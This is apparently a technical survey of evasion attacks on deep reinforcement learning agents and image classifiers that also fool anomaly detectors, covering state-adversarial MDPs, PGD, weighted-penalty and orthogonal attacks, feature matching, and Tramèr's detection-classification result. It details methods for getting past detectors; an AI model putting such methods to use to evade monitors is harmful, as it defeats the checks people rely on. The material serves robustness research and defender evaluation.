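# Attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents that also evade the agent's detector

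## Reinforcement learning agents, perturbed observations and detectors

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the rewards grow over many attempts. The trained network is called the agent. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list games, robotics, autonomous driving and energy management among the method's uses.

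Deep reinforcement learning agents rely on neural networks, so a small, well-chosen change to their input can produce a badly wrong output. Attacks that exploit this weakness in an already trained system are called evasion attacks, as opposed to attacks that tamper with training. Defenders can train the agent to be less sensitive to such changes, or they can leave it unchanged and add a detector that raises an alarm when observations or actions look abnormal. A detector's usefulness depends on whether an attacker who knows about it can mislead the agent without triggering the alarm.

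### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent receives only an observation o, which contains part of the information in the state.

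The Atari game Pong is a standard test case. The agent moves a paddle to return a ball, gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, and loses one when the ball passes its own. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation gives the observation as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and the action as one of six joystick commands. The state includes the ball's velocity, which a single image cannot show, so agents usually take the last few images as input. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the agent's score lies between −21 and 21.

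In simulated robot tasks, the agent observes a few measured numbers instead of pixels. In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a two-legged figure has to walk forward. The observation consists of 17 numbers: eight positions and joint angles, and nine velocities. The action consists of six torques, one for each hinge. At each step, the agent receives a fixed reward for staying upright plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso leaves the height range of 0.8 to 2.0 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

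The total reward over an episode is the return. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. For this purpose most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy, and it obeys a recursive equation:

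V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The function Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Some agents estimate Q with a network and pick the action with the highest estimate.

### Perturbing what the agent observes

An observation perturbation is a change η that the attacker adds to the observation o before the agent receives it. The agent chooses its action based on o + η, but the environment responds to that action from its true state. In Pong, for example, the attacker changes the image the agent sees but not the ball's actual position.

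The perturbation budget ε limits the size of η. Most work measures size by the maximum norm, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, which allows every number in the observation to change by up to ε. Other norms count how many numbers change or measure the Euclidean length of the whole change. Budgets do not carry over between environments. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the budget to raw sensor values and therefore sets a separate one for each task. A raw change of 0.05 would shift the walker's observed torso height by five centimetres and an observed joint angle by about three degrees.

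Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual mathematical form, the state-adversarial MDP. They add to the ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. The adversary replaces s by some ν(s) in B(s), the agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment moves on from s itself. For an agent whose policy no longer changes, the value under the strongest possible adversary satisfies

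V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The action probabilities depend on the false state ŝ, and everything else in the equation depends on the true state s. This is again a recursive equation of the same type, so finding the strongest attack on a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the reward reversed.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy earns no reward once an adversary swaps the states it observes, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected because its actions don't depend on its observations. They also proved that, against the strongest adversary, the defender may have no single policy that is best in every state.

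Another of their theorems shows that the loss of value under attack is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities on true and on perturbed states. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) An observation attack therefore does harm only by changing what the agent does, and a detector could in principle look for that change. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while discounted returns can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below roughly 0.01.

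### Finding a harmful perturbation

The simplest attack takes one step along a gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here J is a loss that is low when the network gives its usual answer. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each input number increases J, then moves every number by the full ε in that direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) first applied the method to trained reinforcement learning agents, on Atari games, with a loss that grows as the agent's preferred action becomes less probable.

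Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes suffice. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by εmn. A typical Atari agent takes four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.001, the output shifts by about 2.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their typical effect is smaller by a factor of √28,224, or 168, so robustness to random sensor noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

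Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient before each step and clipping the perturbation to the budget after it. Fan and colleagues, for instance, used 25 steps of 0.05ε each. Recomputing the gradient matters because a deep network is only roughly linear, so the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one a little further on.

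The Carlini and Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that achieves a chosen wrong output. Requiring a particular output is a constraint that standard optimisers handle badly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty and minimises

‖η‖ + c · f(x + η)

The function f is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the output that the attacker wants. The weight c sets how much the attack favors success over a small change, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1. With weights above 1 it always succeeded, but it made larger changes than necessary. Attackers later use the same technique, turning a constraint into a weighted penalty, to deal with detectors.

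When applied to an agent step by step, all these methods make the current action worse without accounting for its later effects. An attacker can do better by learning from whole episodes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained a second network by reinforcement learning to output the perturbations directly. This is hard when the observation is an image, because the attacker's action is then an image too.

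*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the agent's action probabilities should shift, so it works with a handful of probabilities instead of thousands of pixels. The actor then uses gradients to look for the perturbation within ε that pushes the agent furthest in that direction. It needs the agent's weights but no training of its own.

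The Pong agent normally scored 21. Random noise with ε = 0.0002 left the score at 21, a short-sighted attack on the agent's best action lowered it to −10, and the learned attack lowered it to −21, the lowest possible score. On the walking robot with ε = 0.05, the return fell from 4,472 to 3,007 under random noise, to 2,869 under a short-sighted attack that maximises the change in the agent's output, and to 804 under the learned attack.

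On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Pong budget equals about a twentieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the frame as such an image would round the change away. The result holds for an attacker who can write directly into the agent's numerical input, but it is little evidence about one who can only tamper with a camera.

Training against attacks helped, but the trained agents still lost much of their return when attacked. A walker trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues earned a return of 4,487 undisturbed and 1,042 under the learned attack. The best of the hardened walkers that Sun and colleagues tested lost almost half of its return, from 4,178 to 2,248. These losses raise the question of whether a separate detector could detect attacks that the agent cannot withstand.

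### What a detector outputs

A detector computes an anomaly score D from an observation, an action or a sequence of them, and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold τ. Its owner usually sets τ on clean data by running the agent without any attack, recording the scores, and choosing a value that only a small share of them, say 1 percent, exceed. A practical advantage of this method is that it requires no examples of attacks.

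A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean cases that raise an alarm, and its true positive rate is the share of attacked cases that do. Lowering the threshold τ raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

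The meaning of a false positive rate depends on whether a "case" is one observation or a whole episode. A rate of 1 percent per observation means an average of ten false alarms in a clean walker episode of 1,000 steps. If the alarms are independent, fewer than one clean episode in 20,000 passes without any. To hold the rate at 1 percent per episode, the owner would need a detector that raises only about one false alarm per 100,000 observations, and would have to record several hundred clean episodes to estimate so small a rate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, write that machine-learned anomaly detection is particularly difficult because it needs very low false positive and false negative rates together.

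Published detection rates are often for single observations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran two detectors on 1,000 perturbed states from each of several attacks, on Pong and two other Atari games, and treated a low detection rate as a sign of stealth. Such a rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. It also doesn't show how much a detector could improve by combining many frames of one game.

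The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much there is to gain. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

Suppose an agent normally goes left half the time and right half the time, but under attack goes left 80 percent of the time. The divergence of attacked from normal behaviour is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An observer who knows both distributions gains that much evidence per action on average. After 24 actions, the total is about 4.6 nats, or odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an attack. If the agent instead went left 55 percent of the time under attack, the divergence would be 0.005 nats, and reaching the same confidence would take about 920 actions. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and observing more actions doesn't help to detect the attack. The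 divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. In the 80 percent case, the divergence of normal from attacked behaviour, KL(Q‖P), is 0.22 nats.

An alarm protects the agent only if the system responds to it. The system can stop, which suits a factory arm better than a robot in mid-stride. It can replace the suspect observation with a cleaned or predicted one and let the agent continue. It can also hand control to a fallback, such as a simpler controller that does not use the suspect sensor. Zhang and colleagues mention an early scheme in which a master agent detects the adversary and switches between several policies. Schott and colleagues describe safety shields, which block actions that break a safety rule and substitute safe ones.

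What an attacker has to do depends on how the system responds to a detection. If the system replaces suspect observations, the attack has to work on whatever the agent finally receives. If the system stops, an attacker who wants only disruption can trigger the detector on purpose.

### What the attacker knows

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. When an agent has a detector, the attacker's knowledge of the agent and of the detector each needs its own label.

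| Access | To the agent | To the detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, training data | Scoring rule, any weights, threshold, the clean data behind it |
| Grey-box | A part, such as the architecture without the weights | A part, such as the scoring rule without the threshold |
| Black-box | At most, the actions that follow from chosen observations | At most, whether an alarm follows |

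An attacker can have different levels of access to the agent and the detector. A company might publish an agent's weights but keep its detector private, which gives outsiders white-box access to the agent and black-box access to the detector. Black-box access can also reveal less about the detector than about the agent. Anyone who watches a robot can see its actions, but the detector may send its alarms only to an operator, in which case the attacker can't see which inputs trigger them.

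Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as white-box attacks. For detectors, it is clearer to treat adaptiveness and level of access separately, because an attacker who knows only that a system cross-checks its sensors, and plans around that, is mounting an adaptive attack with grey-box access to the detector.

Keeping an agent's details secret may protect it less than its owner hopes. Fan and colleagues attacked robot controllers without seeing their weights or querying them. For each controller, they trained a substitute policy using 20 recorded episodes of normal behaviour and practice in a matching simulator, then computed perturbations on the substitute. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, the attack caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access to the controller.

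### Misleading the agent and the detector together

With a detector in place, the attacker has to solve a joint problem:

minimise the agent's return, subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε and D(o + η) ≤ τ

An attacker who ignores the detector drops the last condition. One who knows the scoring rule and can compute gradients through it may replace that condition with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did with theirs, and run PGD on

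L(o + η) − λ · D(o + η), subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

L measures the damage, for instance the loss that FGSM increases. The weight λ sets the penalty for appearing suspicious to the detector. At λ = 0 the attack is non-adaptive, and at a very large λ the attacker avoids detection but does no damage. At intermediate values, there may or may not be a perturbation that both damages the agent and evades the detector.

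In a small example, an agent reads two sensors, x and y, that measure the same quantity. It goes right if x is positive and left otherwise, and does not use y. The detector raises an alarm if x and y differ by more than 0.2. The clean reading is (0.3, 0.3), so the agent goes right, but the attacker wants it to go left.

Moving x alone to −0.1 turns the agent, but the sensors then differ by 0.4 and the alarm goes off. Moving both sensors to −0.1 turns the agent and leaves no difference between them. The two attacks are the same size in the maximum norm, since the largest single change is 0.4 in each. The reading (0, 0.2) also turns the agent without setting off the alarm, and its largest change is 0.3, the same as the attacker needs when there is no detector. This detector therefore doesn't force an attacker who can alter both sensors to make a larger change.

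Suppose now that the attacker cannot change y. To turn the agent, x has to be 0 or less, but the alarm stays silent only if x is at least 0.1. No number meets both conditions, so having one sensor outside the attacker's reach rules out a joint solution, however well the attacker knows the detector and however long the search runs.

However, the detector protects only states in which the agent's decision is not close. With y fixed, a clean reading of (0.15, 0.15) can still be attacked, because x can drop to 0 while staying within 0.2 of y. If sensor readings often differ by 0.3 without an attack, the owner has to raise the threshold τ to avoid constant false alarms, which makes the attack at (0.3, 0.3) possible.

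The penalty form behaves as expected when the damage is −x, the score is the difference between the sensors, and the budget is 0.4. If both sensors can move, every positive λ leads to the silent attack at (−0.1, −0.1). If y is fixed, the search fails for every λ, as it should. A λ below 1 drives x down to −0.1 and sets off the alarm, and a λ above 1 leaves x at 0.3, where nothing happens.

On a real network, an attack can fail in the same way even when a joint solution exists, because the optimiser stalled on a flat or misleading gradient or the experimenter tried too few weights. A failed adaptive attack therefore supports the detector only to the extent that the attack was carried out well.

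### Attacks over a whole episode

The two-sensor example covers a single decision. An agent makes hundreds in a row, and the attacker has to lower the episode's return while evading the detector at each step.

Perturbations therefore have effects beyond their own step. A wrong action changes the next state, which changes every later observation, including those the attacker leaves alone. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along trajectories as a difference from supervised learning. It can help the attacker, who may steer the agent early and gently towards a state where a small perturbation is enough, such as the reading of 0.15 above. It can also expose the attacker, because an agent in an unusual state produces unusual observations even when nobody is perturbing them.

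*PolicyGuard* (2026) relies on the second effect. It defends against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, rather than evasion attacks, but its detector likewise takes in both observations and actions. In an adaptive test on the Atari game Breakout, the attacker optimised the trigger pattern to look normal to the detector, which still reached an AUROC of 0.837. *PolicyGuard* attributes this partly to triggered actions that lead the game away from its normal course, and partly to the trigger having been fitted to an earlier version of the detector than the one evaluated. A single AUROC figure cannot separate the two causes, and an attacker with white-box access to the detector in use might do better.

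A detector can also add up scores over many steps, which lets it respond to a deviation too faint to notice in any single frame, though with some delay. The analysis of Zhang and colleagues assumes an adversary whose perturbation depends only on the current state of the environment. That is not enough against a detector with memory, because a perturbation that goes undetected after low scores may trigger an alarm after high ones. If the attacker includes the detector's running total in the state and trains on this enlarged problem, the current state is enough again, but the attacker must know or estimate that total.

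Finally, the attacker of a running agent cannot undo a failed attempt. Someone attacking an image classifier can make many attempts on a stored picture and submit only one that works. An attacker of a running agent may compare candidates on a private copy or a learned model, as Fan and colleagues do, but then has to commit to one on the real agent. If the model predicts the next observation slightly wrongly, a plan that was predicted to stay just under the detector's threshold may cross it, so a careful attacker has to leave a margin and accept doing less damage.

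The attacker also has little time to compute. The simulated walker acts every 0.008 seconds by default. On a physical robot at that pace, a 25-step PGD attack would have about a third of a millisecond per step to compute the gradients of both the agent and the detector. A simulation pauses while the attacker computes, so experiments run entirely in simulation don't include this constraint.

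## How detectors for image classifiers fared against attackers who knew them

Researchers built detectors for image classifiers before they built them for agents. An image classifier assigns a single picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and its decision doesn't affect later inputs, so it presents the simplest form of the joint problem of fooling a model and its detector. Between 2017 and 2021, detectors that had caught nearly every attack in their designers' tests repeatedly failed against attacks designed to evade them. Good results against non-adaptive attacks are therefore weak evidence that a proposed detector for agents will work against an attacker who knows about it.

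Most of the tests used MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (larger photographs). A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. All false positive rates for these detectors are per image.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a neural network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Three used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data, on the theory that attacks show up in the patterns that vary least. Two applied other statistical tests. The last two blurred the image or switched off random parts of the network, on the assumption that an attack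 would not survive the change.

Each detector faced up to three kinds of attacker. The "zero-knowledge" attacker did not know a detector existed, so its attack was non-adaptive. The "perfect-knowledge" attacker had white-box access to the detector. The "limited-knowledge" attacker had grey-box access and knew the detector's type and training method, but not its weights or exact training data.

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class to a digit classifier and trained the network to assign attacked images to it. The detector caught 98.5 percent of non-adaptive attacks. A white-box attacker ran the usual attack on the new network with an ordinary digit as the target, and succeeded every time. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

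To test the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one copy of the defended network on each half. They computed perturbations on the first copy and applied them to the second, whose weights the attacker never saw. The attack worked 98 percent of the time, with perturbations of average length 5.3. The same procedure on undefended networks also worked 98 percent of the time, with an average length of 5.1. Keeping the weights secret made the attacker use larger perturbations, but adding the detector made them only slightly larger still.

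When the detector was a separate network, the attack needed a loss that covered both. If Z(x) are the classifier's scores for N classes and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the combined function keeps the N scores and adds one more:

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

As long as the top score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attack that makes G choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. This attack succeeded every time against a second detector for digits, which had caught 98 percent of non-adaptive attacks, and its perturbations had an average length of 2.31.

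The hardest of the ten detectors to evade ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off each time, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It caught 75 percent of attacks on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were not adapted to it. The first adaptive attack used the same kind of combined function and largely failed. The detector still caught 60 percent, so it would have seemed to work if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. They traced the failure to their own loss function, which computed the variation from probabilities. These change by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single weight between the terms suited all of it. They then averaged the ordinary attack loss over several copies of the network with random parts switched off, and this attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. It needed perturbations almost twice as large as usual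 on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they were still invisible.

Another detector depended on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. The minor patterns that revealed attacks consisted mostly of these border pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

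### The odds-ratio test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that checks how a classifier's scores respond to random noise. If the classifier assigns image x to class y, the detector computes for every other class i

Tᵢ(x) = E[(zᵢ(x + n) − z_y(x + n)) − (zᵢ(x) − z_y(x))]

where z are the scores, n is random noise and E is the average over many draws of it. Tᵢ measures how much ground class i gains on the winning class when noise is added. The detector standardises this number for each pair of classes and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold.

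Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier scores "dog" at 20 and "cat" at 5. When noise is added to the picture, the average scores are 12 and 9, so "cat" has gained 12 points on "dog". A clean picture of a dog might score 10 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" without noise, and 9.5 and 2.2 with it, so "cat" gains only 0.7. The larger gain reveals the attack and also suggests that the true class is "cat".

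Roth and colleagues expected noise to push an attacked image's scores back towards the original class, because they found that the image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the collection. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their detector at best caught 99.1 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. When they used the gains in score to correct the label, accuracy on attacked images was 92.7 percent. They also tried an adaptive attack, which computed each PGD step on an average of 100 noisy copies so that the perturbation would survive the noise. The detector caught 71.4 percent of these attacks, at a false positive rate of 4.5 percent.

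Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, rearranged the formula into two parts:

Tᵢ(x) = E[zᵢ(x + n) − z_y(x + n)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

The first part is high when noise easily changes the classifier's answer. The second part is high when the classifier is very confident without noise. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, so the first part is abnormally high. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's score, so the second part is abnormally high. Averaging over noisy copies, as in the adaptive attack by Roth and colleagues, returns the first part to normal but leaves the second abnormal.

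An attacker therefore needs a wrong answer with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues obtained it by feature matching. They took a clean image x′ from another class and searched within the budget for the perturbation that minimises

‖z(x + η) − z(x′)‖²

The attacked image then has nearly the same scores as a real image of the wrong class. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 percent of the attacks, or 10 percent in a stronger version that combined ten kinds of noise. When the attack also matched the scores under noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the false positive rate. The attack budget was 8/255, the same budget at which the detector's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4 percent.

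Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack, but theirs matched the average scores of a class instead of the scores of one image. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the odds-ratio test caught at most 2.2 percent of their attacks. They then trained a new detector on these attacks. It caught 62.7 percent of them, but only 1.7 percent once they attacked the new detector too. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9 percent of attacks, which was lower than its false positive rate on clean images.

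Feature matching works against any detector that uses only a network's internal values, if a small perturbation can reproduce the values of a clean input. Researchers later used it against a detector for reinforcement learning agents. But Tramèr and colleagues expected it to fail if the classifier had been trained to resist attacks, because it is hard to change such a classifier's scores enough to match those of a clean input.

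### What makes an adaptive attack strong

The odds-ratio test was one of thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence tested it against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Even so, known techniques were enough to show that all thirteen were weaker than reported. In their own tests, the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, or combined so many terms in one loss that the search made no progress on any of them.

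Successful attackers started with plain gradient descent on one simple loss, computed through the whole defence, and added complications only when that failed. If the defence contains a randomised step, the attacker averages the gradient over the randomness. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attack closer to success. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser can return a useless perturbation.

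One defence had a separate detector for each class and checked an image only with the detector for the class that the classifier had chosen. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to fool whichever wrong-class detector was easiest, which might not be the detector for the chosen class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class in advance, altered the image just enough for the classifier to choose that class, and then worked only on fooling that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, their attack reduced the share of images on which the defence held from 30 to 11 percent.

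A variant of the same defence fell from 55 to 37 percent, and further attempts barely lowered either figure. So a detector can keep some robustness under a careful attack. However, these detectors had been trained against attacks, and ordinary training of the classifier against attacks would have given more than 37 percent.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

The obvious adaptive attack minimises the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call a common failure of this attack "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The search uses up the perturbation budget lowering a detector score that is already below the threshold, while the classifier still gives the right answer. It can also use up the budget on a classifier that is already fooled, while the detector still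 flags the image.

λ is hard to choose because the two goals often conflict. Suppose at some point in the search the direction that best fools the classifier is u = (1, 0) and the direction that best lowers the detector's score is v = (−0.8, 0.6). A step along u + λv helps with both only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. Below that range the step raises the detector's score, and above it the step undoes progress in fooling the classifier. If the detector's gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its size, the useful range becomes 8 to 12.5, so no fixed λ works at both points.

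Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid choosing a weight. The "selective" attack works on one goal at a time. While the classifier gives the right answer, each step follows u, and once the classifier is fooled, each step follows v. The "orthogonal" attack does the same but first removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. A step against the classifier becomes

u − (u·v / v·v) v

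In the example, this is (0.36, 0.48). It makes about a third as much progress against the classifier as u would, but to a first approximation it leaves the detector's score unchanged.

They tried both attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot detector plants weaknesses in the classifier that lure attackers into making recognisable perturbations. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal values. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector examines how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. The table gives the share of attacks that made the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class without setting off the detector, with the threshold set for 5 percent false positives.

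| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

The figures show that the original tests were too weak. They are less informative about the orthogonal step itself, because the comparison is with the original papers' attacks, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum. On dense-layer analysis, the simpler selective attack did more than twice as well as the orthogonal one at the smaller budget. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to a new detector without considering how that detector works.

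### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The pattern has largely held since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews more than a decade of defences and describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) states that adaptive attackers routinely bypass detectors that lack a mathematical guarantee, and offers such a guarantee.

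Some defences do hold up against attackers who know them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that stop a system from recognising the objects in a picture. An adaptive attack easily bypassed one defence, called SAC, but hardly affected another, called PAD. According to the study, this is because PAD looks for properties that patches need to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. The odds-ratio test lacked this protection because an attack could work without the feature the test looked for.

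Detectors of AI-generated images have also done badly, though their attackers have an easier job because they do not have to fool a classifier at the same time. *RAID* (2025) found that seven such detectors generally lacked robustness to white-box attacks. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), changes of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced the AUROC of three detectors to 0.5 or less. That attack targeted the image-reconstruction network on which the detectors rely, without using the detectors' own scores.

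Designers now usually test new detectors against adaptive attacks, but the quality of these tests varies. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes the orthogonal attack and measures how often an attack fools both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks aimed at both. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss with no adjustable weight, so the objection to weighted sums applies to its test. Nearly all of the thirteen defences of 2020 had passed their designers' adaptive tests, so passing such a test is weak evidence for a new detector until someone else has attacked it.

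Outside attacks may become easier to obtain. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without human help.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. A classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the clean image correctly without an alarm and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Tramèr proved that any such system can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images without needing an alarm.

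The new classifier first runs the old system and returns its label if the detector raises no alarm. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and therefore at most ε from the clean one. The old system was robust at that distance, so an accepted image there must have the right label. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

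The agent with two sensors is a small example. If the clean reading is (0.3, 0.3) and the attacker can change only x, moving x to −0.1 triggers the detector. The detector accepts readings with y = 0.3 only when x is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent goes right for all of those readings. The information used to detect the attack is therefore also enough to recover the correct action.

For images, the search would take an infeasible amount of computation, since it would have to explore a vast space through a neural network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because researchers knew of no way to gain robustness by using more computation on each image. The amount of training data seemed to limit robust classifiers, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

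Published claims about a detector can be checked by working out how robust a classifier they imply. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to hold on 75 percent of images at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy under attack at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most had been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them. One was claimed to detect adaptive changes to digits at a distance larger than the typical gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could replace one digit with the other.

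The theorem still allows detectors to help. A converse result turns a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε/2 into a detector that is robust at size ε, again with a great deal of computation, so adding a detector can roughly double the perturbation size a system withstands. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match this closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent at 4/255, and one detector had 37 percent at 8/255.

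### Detectors that read a history

The argument applies almost unchanged to agents whose detector judges each observation separately, with an acceptable action in the true state replacing the correct label. One can also treat a whole history as a single input in which each observation is changed by at most ε. The theorem then assumes that the alarm always comes before the agent's first unacceptable action.

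A detector that gathers evidence over time usually offers a weaker guarantee. It may let several bad actions pass and still be useful if it raises the alarm before the agent has lost much of its return. During that delay the detector accepts histories that lead to bad actions, so the search could select one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this kind of detector can be turned into a robust agent, and the poor record of robust agents isn't evidence against it.

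The proof also requires a clean input that is close to the attacked one and that the detector accepts. Once wrong actions have led an agent into an unusual state, the detector may flag even the agent's unperturbed history, and the search may then find nothing.

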